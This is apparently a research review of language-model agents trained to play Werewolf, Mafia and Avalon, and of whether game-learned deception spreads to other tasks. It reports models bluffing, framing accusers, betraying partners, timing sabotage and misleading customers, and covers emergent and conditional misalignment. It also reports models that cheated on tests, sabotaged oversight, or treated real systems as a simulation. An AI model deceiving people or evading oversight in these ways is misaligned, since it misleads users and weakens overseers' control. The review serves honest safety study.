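*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) had four OpenAI models play a text game in which players search a locked house for a key while one of them tries to murder the rest. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement and vote on whom to banish. The killer can always choose other actions, but its prompt makes killing its task. The models killed about 1.4 players per game.

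Killers often denied the crime and accused someone else. In games played by GPT-3 Curie, one of the smaller models, players who had witnessed the murder voted against the killer 82 percent of the time without a discussion and 70 percent of the time after one. Since these eyewitnesses already knew the killer, discussion could only mislead them. Eyewitnesses in GPT-3.5's games always voted correctly.

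More advanced models were better at playing the killer. The other players banished them in 36 percent of games, compared with 51 percent for less advanced models. They were hardly more careful about being seen, with eyewitnesses present at 20 percent of their murders and 21 percent of those by less advanced models. The difference came mostly from players who had seen nothing and had to rely on the discussion. More advanced general-purpose models therefore seem to be more persuasive even without training on the game, although GPT-3.5 did better than the newer GPT-4 on most measures.

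### Bluffs and sacrifices from a prompt alone

Foaster ran a six-player Werewolf tournament among seven models and recorded their private reasoning and public statements. When the real Seer exposed a Werewolf played by Grok 4, the Werewolf claimed to be the Seer and said it had checked its accuser, who was a Werewolf. The bluff persuaded the last undecided villager, and the real Seer was eliminated. The trained LSPO agent used the same bluff.

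In another game, the village had turned against a Werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Werewolf's partner reasoned that one vote could not save its teammate, and voted with the majority to protect its own cover. The reward used by Xu and colleagues makes a sacrifice worthwhile in this situation, but Gemini had no such reward. Foaster says one version of Kimi K2 went further and sometimes led the attack on its partner. These are selected games, so they show that untrained models use these tactics, but not how often.

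Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, provide a larger sample of one tactic, accusing the accuser. In 14,000 games among ten models, the mafioso and a detective who knew the mafioso's identity each tried to convince one villager. Accused mafiosi almost always accused the detective in return, whether or not it worked. The program chose the night's victim at random, so the games provide no evidence about targeting.

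Costa and Vicente also found that a simple formula predicts the mafioso's chance of winning, p:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = v · (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If m exceeds d by 0.5, the mafioso wins 62 percent of games when v is 1 and 73 percent when v is 2. In the actual games, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly as the villager 86 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 51 percent of the time. Because the same mafioso can have quite different win rates against different villagers, win rates from separate studies of trained Werewolves are not comparable measures of deception.

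In the WOLF games of Agarwal and colleagues, untrained Werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the village won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. Listeners' judgements of whether a statement was deceptive matched the speaker's own label only slightly more than half the time. But suspicion of the Werewolves rose from about 52 to 62 percent over a game as they had to keep talking.

### Comparison with people

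It is less clear whether untrained models deceive as well as people do. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts up to the end of each day and tried to name the two mafiosi. It got at least one right in 52 percent of its attempts on GPT-4o's games and 59 percent on the human games.

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive more effectively than people. However, the difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 percentage points even if every attempt is treated as independent. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which makes a lucky guess more likely. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's, so the transcripts differ in much more than the quality of the lies. The results are compatible with GPT-4o hiding about as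 well as people, or somewhat better.

The newest study, *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), analysed how 12 untrained models talked in 150 Chinese games. It compared ordinary Werewolves with ordinary Villagers, leaving out roles such as the Seer, whose duties affect what they say. The Werewolves used fewer aggressive words than the Villagers, but more words expressing certainty and more expressing doubt. Human raters who did not know the roles found that the Werewolves explained themselves more than necessary and tried harder to appear trustworthy.

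These habits only sometimes reveal a Werewolf. Five language models, each shown a single statement, distinguished Werewolves from Villagers with 61 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nobody checked whether the statements were true, so the study measures differences between the roles, not how often they lie.

Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of the role prompt directly. Six models wrote speeches for 200 moments from the recorded games, once as a Villager and once as a Werewolf told to speak like a Villager, with the same public discussion each time. The Werewolf prompt made their language more certain. A model can therefore respond to its role before any training in the game, as a trained role-conditioned policy does.

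### Waiting to strike

Untrained models can also delay an attack. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, GPT-5.1 played repeated games of Avalon at different reasoning settings, which control how long it thinks before acting. At the lowest setting, evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 27 of 76 five-player games, and in none of six further games. At the two higher settings, they did so in 9 of 12. Twelve games is a small sample, and the agents remembered earlier games, so a habit picked up in one could have affected several others. Still, the results suggest that more thinking can improve the timing of a betrayal without changing the model's weights.

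The Assassin also correctly identified Merlin in at least two thirds of its attempts at every setting. A random guess among the three good players would be right one third of the time. However, each setting had only three or four attempts.

Evil players also benefited from the agents' memory of earlier games. After every game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another. Over 50 games, the two players with the best reputations after game 20 later received 46 percent more places on approved missions than the two with the worst. Roles changed from game to game, so a player could earn trust honestly and abuse it after drawing an evil role. Some agents noticed this risk and warned the others not to choose teams by past behaviour. Abusing trust in this way is closer to ordinary betrayal than most of what trained agents have done, because the victim's trust is based on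 a real record of cooperation.

Some models struggle to hold back from eliminating a player, though. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, and the Werewolves lose if the Jester is voted out. When GPT-4.1 played the Werewolves, they voted out the Jester on the first day in 13 of 20 games, treating that player as one more villager to eliminate.

### The trained systems compared

The table shows where each trained system's tactics came from and what its researchers measured. "Sparing a target" means passing up a kill or an act of sabotage.

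| System | Source of the tactics | What the reward or labels favoured | Could it spare a target? | Language model's weights changed? | Counted or illustrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-player Werewolf agent with GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Winning, kills, misled votes | Not at night | No | First-night victims counted; bluffs and sacrifices illustrated |
| LSPO | Llama, then search | Winning, survival, votes | Not at night | Yes | Guesses about roles counted; bluffs illustrated |
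| MaKTO | Human experts and designers | Moves that fit the designers' rules | Yes, but labelled unacceptable | Yes | Opponents' mistakes counted; choice of victims not reported |
| Thinker | Human games | Winning, survival, being believed | Unclear | No | Obvious blunders counted |
| One Night Werewolf agent | Designers and GPT-4's games | Winning | No night kills | No | GPT-4's lies counted; the trained agent's illustrated |
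| DeepRole | Self-play and search | Winning | Yes | No language model | Sabotage not reported |
| Strategist | A language model's written advice, then search | Success in test games and discussions | Yes | No | Illustrated |
| Avalon Assassin | Pretrained model | Winning | Yes, on missions | Yes | Length of replies counted; sabotage and guesses at Merlin not reported |
| One Night Werewolf Minion | Designers | Moving votes onto a chosen player | No night kills | Yes | Counted |
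| Qwen3-4B in The Resistance | Pretrained model and stronger models' winning games | Winning other games | Yes | Yes | Sabotage counted |
| Among Us crewmates | Pretrained model | Winning, tasks, suspicion of the imposter | Cannot kill | Yes | Illustrated |

Only the Resistance experiment by He and colleagues let the model choose whether to attack, used a reward that did not single out attacks, and counted attacks before and after training. The untrained model already sabotaged most of its missions, so training only temporarily strengthened an existing tendency.

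### What training can take credit for

The first improvement is less predictable targeting, seen in the first-night kills of Xu and colleagues' agent. Its network began by imitating untrained GPT-3.5 agents, so its later choices moved away from its initial habits, although the list of candidate moves may also have made its targeting less predictable.

Xu and colleagues also attached the same network to models it had never trained with. The average win rate rose from 23 to 35 percent with GPT-4, from 14 to 19 percent with LLaMA-7B, and from 11 to 21 percent with ChatGLM-6B. Training had therefore produced a way of choosing moves that worked with several models, although the models themselves still generated the lies.

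LSPO and the Thinker also provide good evidence that training reduces blunders such as accidental confessions. Stronger untrained models seldom make such basic mistakes, but they make subtler ones. In Foaster's games, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, playing as Werewolves, named the player their side had attacked on a night when nobody died. Only the Werewolves and the Witch could have known who that was. Kimi K2 tried to recover by claiming to be the Witch. None of the studies of trained agents tests whether training prevents this kind of slip.

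The best numbers are for identifying players' roles. The Werewolves in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* became better at identifying the Seer and the Doctor. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, all five models trained to find Werewolves improved, by 9 to 21 percentage points. Reinforcement learning does not always account for the whole gain. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the share of votes for the hidden player rose from 41 to 63 percent after imitation alone, then to 82 percent after 180 steps of reinforcement learning.

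Better timing is harder to attribute to training. Training is a plausible cause of the Avalon Assassin's patience, but longer thinking also made GPT-5.1 more patient, and training made the Resistance model strike sooner.

Untrained models already lied and killed, so these improvements don't explain why the agents do either. The trained agents also usually had little choice. Werewolves in the seven-player games had to name a victim every night, and MaKTO's labels trained its Werewolves not to skip a kill. Werewolves had more choice about lying, since they could stay silent, but the pretrained models could already lie.

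### An agent with an adjustable win rate

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *DVM*, built an agent that plays nine-player Werewolf at a skill level the user can set. This gives a rough check on whether behaviour follows the reward. One language model predicts the other players' roles, a small network called the Decider chooses actions such as kills and votes, and a second language model writes the speeches. The role predictor and the Decider learned from more than 18,000 human games and then from self-play. The speech-writing model had no training in the game.

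After each game, the program looks up how often people won after making the same sequence of decisions. In the ordinary version, the Decider receives a bonus of

α · (w − 0.5)

where w is that win rate and α sets the size of the bonus. Decisions that won people 80 percent of their games earn 0.3α. In the adjustable version, the Decider does best when w is close to a target chosen by the user. If the target is 30 percent, the decisions that won 80 percent of human games now cost it reward. Smaller rewards for individual steps stay in place.

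The researchers tested the targets with DVM playing on the village side, in 30 games per setting. Raising the target in DVM's reward led to more wins, although the agent fell short of the highest targets. Writing the target into other agents' prompts had little effect on how well they played.

This supports the idea that training follows the reward, but it is little evidence about treachery. The researchers did not vary the target for the Werewolves or report which decisions changed. A Werewolf aiming for a low win rate might spare the Seer, protect a doomed partner or vote badly, and the win rate would not show which. Even with the target at 100 percent, DVM won 20 of 30 games as the Werewolves, only one more than the Thinker. Its advantage was larger as the ordinary Villagers, who have less need to deceive, where it won 19 games to the Thinker's 11.

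### The missing control

A better experiment would train several copies of one language model on the same games, with the same opponents and the same number of updates. The copies would differ only in whether a sacrifice or an attack could earn reward. Researchers would then count how often each copy and the untrained original chose that act.

Even without the 5 points for a successful kill, Xu and colleagues' agent would still learn to attack, because kills bring victory closer. To make attacks unrewarded, the researchers could settle the score after the first day's vote, then offer the Werewolves a kill that could no longer affect it. The prompt would have to make clear that they were free to spare everyone. If the trained copy killed more often than the original model, training would have increased unrewarded aggression.

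To isolate the effect of rewarding sacrifice, one copy of the model could train under the usual rule, in which both Werewolves share a win even if only one survives. A second copy could earn reward only if both survived, so sacrificing a partner would never be rewarded. Suppose the untrained model votes against an accused partner 30 percent of the time, the first copy does so 50 percent of the time, and the second does so 42 percent of the time. Then only 8 points of the first copy's 20-point increase would depend on the reward for sacrifice. The other 12 would come from training in general, perhaps because both copies had become more inclined to vote with the majority.

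Detecting that 8-point difference would take roughly 300 such votes from each copy, and even then the difference would be only twice its standard error. The copies should also face the same recorded situations, as the models did in Cui and colleagues' prompt experiment. Otherwise, a copy that survives longer will face different choices, and the counts will reflect its opportunities as well as its preferences. Each version would also need several training runs, since the Minion's results varied almost fourfold between runs.

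Some existing studies come close to isolating what training added. Wu and colleagues showed that the Thinker's false Seer claims depended on imitating human games. Ye and colleagues have two versions of MaKTO, only one of which was trained with a label favouring attacks on special roles. If they kept the game records, they could count how often each version attacked the Seer or the Witch, with no new training.

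## Whether the learned behaviour is tied to the role

An agent trained to play a Werewolf may lie only when a prompt gives it that role, or training may have made it more likely to mislead people in any setting. Of the researchers who trained agents on Werewolf or Avalon, only He and colleagues appear to have tested this. Outside the games, their model was truthful about as often after reinforcement learning as before, but it misled people in a different way.

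### The case for role-play

The same model often learns to play both sides, so training has to teach it when to deceive as well as how. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* rotated the trained player through innocent, hostile and special roles to keep it from settling into one point of view.

The Qwen3-4B model that He and colleagues trained learned to behave differently in different roles, using the same weights for each. Over 180 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of its Seers' speeches that announced what they had found at night rose from 35 to 63 percent, while its hidden players accused more people they knew to be innocent. A general drift towards dishonesty would not explain why the Seers became more open.

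The rules also permit the lies, which is why Ye and colleagues distinguish bluffing in Werewolf from deception in the real world.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect role-play. A language model predicts how a text will continue, so if the prompt describes a character, the most likely continuation is what that character would say. The paper compares the model to an improvising actor who works out the part during the performance. For example, a model asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not pick one and remember it. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies.

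On this view, a Werewolf's lie is what a Werewolf would probably say next, not part of a plan held by a hidden speaker behind the character. A different role makes different words probable. The speech-writing experiment by Cui and colleagues fits this account, since a new role prompt changed the language of models with no training in the game. But that prompt changed both the speaker's identity and its goal, so it is unclear which mattered.

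The theory does not fully cover these agents, because Shanahan and colleagues focus on models before any reinforcement learning, when the probabilities of different continuations come from human writing. A reward can make a continuation likely because it won games, whether or not it suits the character. Someone cheated by a model in character still loses money, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing a part and acting for oneself becomes "a little moot" once a model can affect the world, for example by sending email.

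### The case for a disposition

Training changes a network's weights, and the network uses those weights in every conversation. A simplified formula shows how a lesson about Werewolf could spread:

π(lie) = s(b + w)

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in direct preference optimization. The number b is a tendency to lie that applies everywhere, and w is added to it only when the prompt assigns the Werewolf role. The values below are invented.

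| | b | w | Lies as a Werewolf | Lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3 | 2 | 27% | 5% |
| After training only as a Werewolf | −2 | 3 | 73% | 12% |
| After training in both roles | −3 | 4 | 73% | 5% |

If lying wins games for the Werewolf, training raises the sum of b and w, but the reward does not determine which of the two rises. In the second row they rise equally, and the model also lies more outside the game. Lying is usually penalised when the model plays a Villager, which lowers b again, and w rises to compensate.

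A real network has billions of weights, and an ordinary task may resemble one role more than another. The example still suggests that testing matters most for agents that played no honest games to counteract what they learned, such as the Avalon Assassin in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, which trained in that role alone. Even training on the innocent side does not guarantee honesty, since the Among Us crewmates made up evidence.

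The argument covers LSPO and MaKTO, whose training changed the language model's weights, but not the agent of Xu and colleagues.

### Success in other games

Several trained agents also did well in slightly different versions of Werewolf, with a different number of players or a Hunter in place of the Guard. But each agent still had a secret role, and winning as a Werewolf still required deceit. Both a good role-player and a habitual liar would do better in these games, so the results demonstrate skill but don't show whether the agents have a general disposition to deceive.

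He and colleagues tried a much wider range of games. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's Elo rating by 42 points across 17 competitive games, and the improvement came from the games with hidden roles. Results in the bluffing games did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the model had become a better bluffer in general.

The agent's skill at deception did not even carry over to a new opponent. The table gives its win rates across six hidden-role games, before and after 180 steps of reinforcement learning, against Gemma-3-27B, its training opponent, and Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training.

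| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Majority side against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |

The majority side improved by about the same amount against both opponents, but the hidden side seems to have learned mainly what worked on Gemma. That is reassuring about the hidden side's ability to deceive unfamiliar opponents, but it is little evidence of how willing it is to try, because an agent can attempt deception and fail.

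### A test outside the games

He and colleagues tested willingness to lie with scenarios from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which honesty conflicts with the model's assigned goal. In a typical scenario, the model has to sell a product with a fault unknown to the customer. The prompt states the fault and gives a reason to lie and a reason not to. A second model plays the customer and asks about the problem. A language model judge then classifies the whole conversation as truthful, a partial lie (leaving out the fault or dodging the question) or falsification (saying something untrue).

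Each version of Qwen3-4B had about 290 conversations:

| Version | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The untrained model was the least truthful of the four. It would assure a customer that a product with a faulty zipper had no known issues, whereas the model after imitation training more often mentioned the fault. That model had learned from winning moves by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, and may have picked up their more careful manner along with their tactics.

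Reinforcement learning then reduced falsification by a further 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 23. Partial lies replaced it, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. He and colleagues connect this with the games, where hidden players made fewer false statements of fact and more accusations that nobody could check. If they are right, the model carried a way of deceiving that it learned in games into a conversation outside Werewolf, without becoming more willing to deceive.

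Silent turns could explain at least part of the shift. After reinforcement learning, the model did nothing on about 4 percent of its turns, compared with 0.1 percent after imitation. A judge could count silence as concealment, and because a conversation has several turns, the silences could affect well over 4 percent of conversations. Overfitting may also have contributed, since the largest shift appeared at 240 steps, when the model had already become worse at unfamiliar games. The number of partial lies that involved a silent turn was not reported.

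The test also gives the model a reason to lie. When Su and colleagues removed the stated reason to lie from their sales-type scenarios, GPT-4o was truthful in 70 percent of cases, up from 37.5 percent, and Llama 3 70B in 52 percent, up from 7 percent. The salesperson is also a role, and one with a motive to hide the fault. The results therefore cover behaviour under pressure, and it remains untested whether game training makes a model mislead someone when it has nothing to gain.

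### Rewards that spread beyond their task

Experiments outside games show that a narrow reward can have broad effects. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on examples of insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Those examples gave the model a lot of text to imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward, which is only a number, could also cause emergent misalignment.

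Researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in one area, such as health, law or car maintenance. They trained other copies to give correct answers. They then asked the models 44 questions outside the training task, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

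Wang and colleagues found that models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on. The models also became less coherent, so the researchers chose versions from before the incoherence passed a set limit. A version of o3-mini without safety training changed more than the ordinary one. Some of the models adopted a different character in their private reasoning, such as a "bad boy". The researchers also trained GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice and found a pattern of activity inside it that they associate with a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

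The parallel with Werewolf is that a reward alone, with no examples to copy, changed behaviour far from the task. But unlike a Werewolf player, someone who asks for medical advice has not agreed to receive false answers. A closer parallel may be another of their experiments, in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Those models deceived and sabotaged oversight more often but did not become broadly misaligned. A game-trained agent could change in a similarly limited way.

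*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models trained on an otherwise ordinary dataset with as little as 1 percent misaligned examples began to lie in situations unlike those examples. A Werewolf agent learns differently, from success in a game that permits lying.

Nothing in El and Zou's market simulations permitted lying. Two language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between competing versions. The models then trained on the winning versions, and in the method shown in the table, they also learned to predict what the audience thought. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault.

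| Fault | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between an untrained and a trained model. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate even as they became more popular. Some of the large relative increases start from very low rates. For example, Llama's 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing was a change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent.

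El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but always on the kind of message they had been trained to write. The results therefore do not show whether a model trained to sell also lies when it is not selling. They support the claim that reward can teach a model to deceive, but do not test whether shared weights carry that behaviour into other tasks, which the argument for a general disposition also requires.

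### The Werewolf prompt as an inoculation

A role prompt might limit how far the lying spreads. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals, which the instruction had not mentioned. It had largely failed to learn the habit that the instruction requested.

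The same method worked on bad behaviour. When the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" came before each example of insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. For example, if a model would answer in Spanish with probability π = 0.05 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the prompt lowers the training loss, −log π, from 3.0 to 0.1.

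Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the effect as the model learning from training what sort of character the assistant is. They argue that an assistant that writes insecure code unasked appears malicious or careless, whereas one that writes it on request appears obedient. A short account of Anthropic's *persona selection model* compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play.

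A Werewolf prompt is much like an inoculation. It comes before the lie and explains it, and it is absent from ordinary conversations. It also makes lying likely before any training on the game. GPT-4, for example, deceived in about 75 percent of its speeches as a Werewolf in One Night Werewolf. Training that only repeats those lies should therefore do little to change the model's general character.

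Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever tactics beat the other players, including ones that the role prompt rarely produced at first. The prompt explains why an agent falsely claims to be the Seer, but it may not explain a newly learned skill at finding the player who is easiest to frame.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt gave no protection when it described a model writing code for users but did not mention errors. Some Werewolf prompts ask for misleading statements, while the voting prompt of Xu and colleagues tells Werewolves only to maximise their side's benefit. A model that knows the game will probably understand that this involves lying, but nobody has measured whether that understanding is enough to give protection. The prompt does not excuse invented evidence from an innocent player, whose own team expects honesty.

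Tan and colleagues also trained only on written examples. The best evidence from reinforcement learning comes from researchers at Anthropic, who found that permitting a model to cheat during training reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent (discussed in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). However, the model was permitted to exploit faulty tests, and nobody has repeated the experiment with permission to deceive other players.

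### Misconduct that waits for a cue

An inoculated model may still misbehave when its input resembles its training context, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They explain it by splitting what a model learns into a general change and a change tied to particular contexts, much like b and w in the simplified formula. A remedy can remove the general change without removing the context-specific one.

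The first of the three remedies they tested was to mix harmful examples with harmless ones. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 22 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a format used in computer code, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. MaKTO's imitation stage also mixed Werewolf examples with about as many general instructions. This might keep the model honest in ordinary conversations without removing a tendency to deceive that reappears when people discuss suspects and votes.

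Training afterwards on 10,000 harmless examples of helpful conversation worked better. Misaligned answers in the coding format fell to 0.41 percent, which was still about ten times the rate without the coding cue.

The remaining remedy was inoculation, and one of the prompts the researchers tried resembles a game role. They trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary conversations mixed with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the false identity almost disappeared without the prompt. Restoring the prompt brought it back in nearly every answer. In some copies, a request to be funny when role-playing also brought it back, and even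 an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters had some effect.

Another experiment dealt directly with lying, using a prompt that told DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly on purpose, "as if playing a game", and to be truthful about everything else. After the model was trained on wrong answers written by another model, 18.4 percent of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned when the same prompt was present. The bad behaviour therefore spread beyond trivia, even though the prompt permitted lying only there. Including the other model's reasoning in the training data reduced the figure to 3.1 percent, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

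A model also seems less affected when it trains on its own answers than on another model's. With a similar trivia prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6 percent after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned replies with two prompts of similar or opposite wording. Werewolf agents that learn by reinforcement train on their own moves, so their behaviour is probably closer to the milder result, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

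Learning to betray only within a game also offers little protection if a model mistakes a real situation for part of the game. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that models told they were in a simulation had discounted signs that real systems were involved. Nobody has reported that these models were trained on games like Werewolf, so the incidents don't show what such training does.

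### How to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would compare five copies of one language model in the same situations. One copy would get no further training, one would only learn to imitate good players, and one would go on from imitation to reinforcement learning in both roles. The other two would get the same amount of reinforcement learning, one only as a Werewolf and the other only as a Villager.

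Some situations would come from recorded games. To remove the role label, the researchers would delete the line that assigns the role and the private knowledge that goes with it, then ask the model for the next speech. To reverse the role, they would keep the public discussion but tell a player who had been a Werewolf that it was a Villager. They could also tell the model that the game was over and ask it to explain truthfully what it had done. A model that was only playing a part should readily admit its lies.

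For the task outside the game, the model might compare suppliers' offers for a buyer who cannot see the documents and trusts its summary. Partway through, a new document would show that the model's first summary had left out a large fee. The prompt would give no reason to hide this, and no choice of supplier would earn the model a reward. In a second version, several colleagues would vote on which supplier had leaked a confidential price, which would add suspects and a vote without assigning anyone the role of Werewolf.

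The table shows how often the trained copies should mislead others under each explanation, compared with the untrained model.

| Situation | Role-play | General disposition | Behaviour tied to game-like cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf game | More often | More often | More often |
| Same game, role label removed | About the same | More often | More often |
| Same game, role changed to Villager | About the same or less | More often | Possibly more often |
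| Ordinary report to the buyer | About the same | More often | About the same |
| Report with suspects and a vote | About the same | More often | More often |

The scoring should include concealment as well as false statements. In the conversations He and colleagues studied, counting only outright falsehoods would have made the model look twice as honest after training. Human judges who didn't know which copy had written each report could compare it with the documents to see what it left out.

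Detecting a small difference would take many conversations. If the untrained model misled the buyer 5 percent of the time and a trained copy did so 10 percent of the time, about 430 independent conversations with each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

An easier start would be to run an existing benchmark, *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024), on a model before and after it trains on the game. The benchmark includes 162 Werewolf prompts, along with tests of whether a model admits ignorance or changes its answer to please the user. Chern, Hu and colleagues ran these on nine models that had not trained on Werewolf for the study. A high lying rate on the Werewolf prompts would only confirm that the model plays the role, because the benchmark counts it as a lie whenever the model pretends not to be a Werewolf. A change in the other test results would be more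 informative about whether the learned behaviour extends beyond the role.

If the copy trained only as a Villager misled the buyer as often as the copy trained only as a Werewolf, practice at betrayal could not be the main explanation. The researchers would then have to look at what both kinds of training shared, such as a reward for persuading other players.
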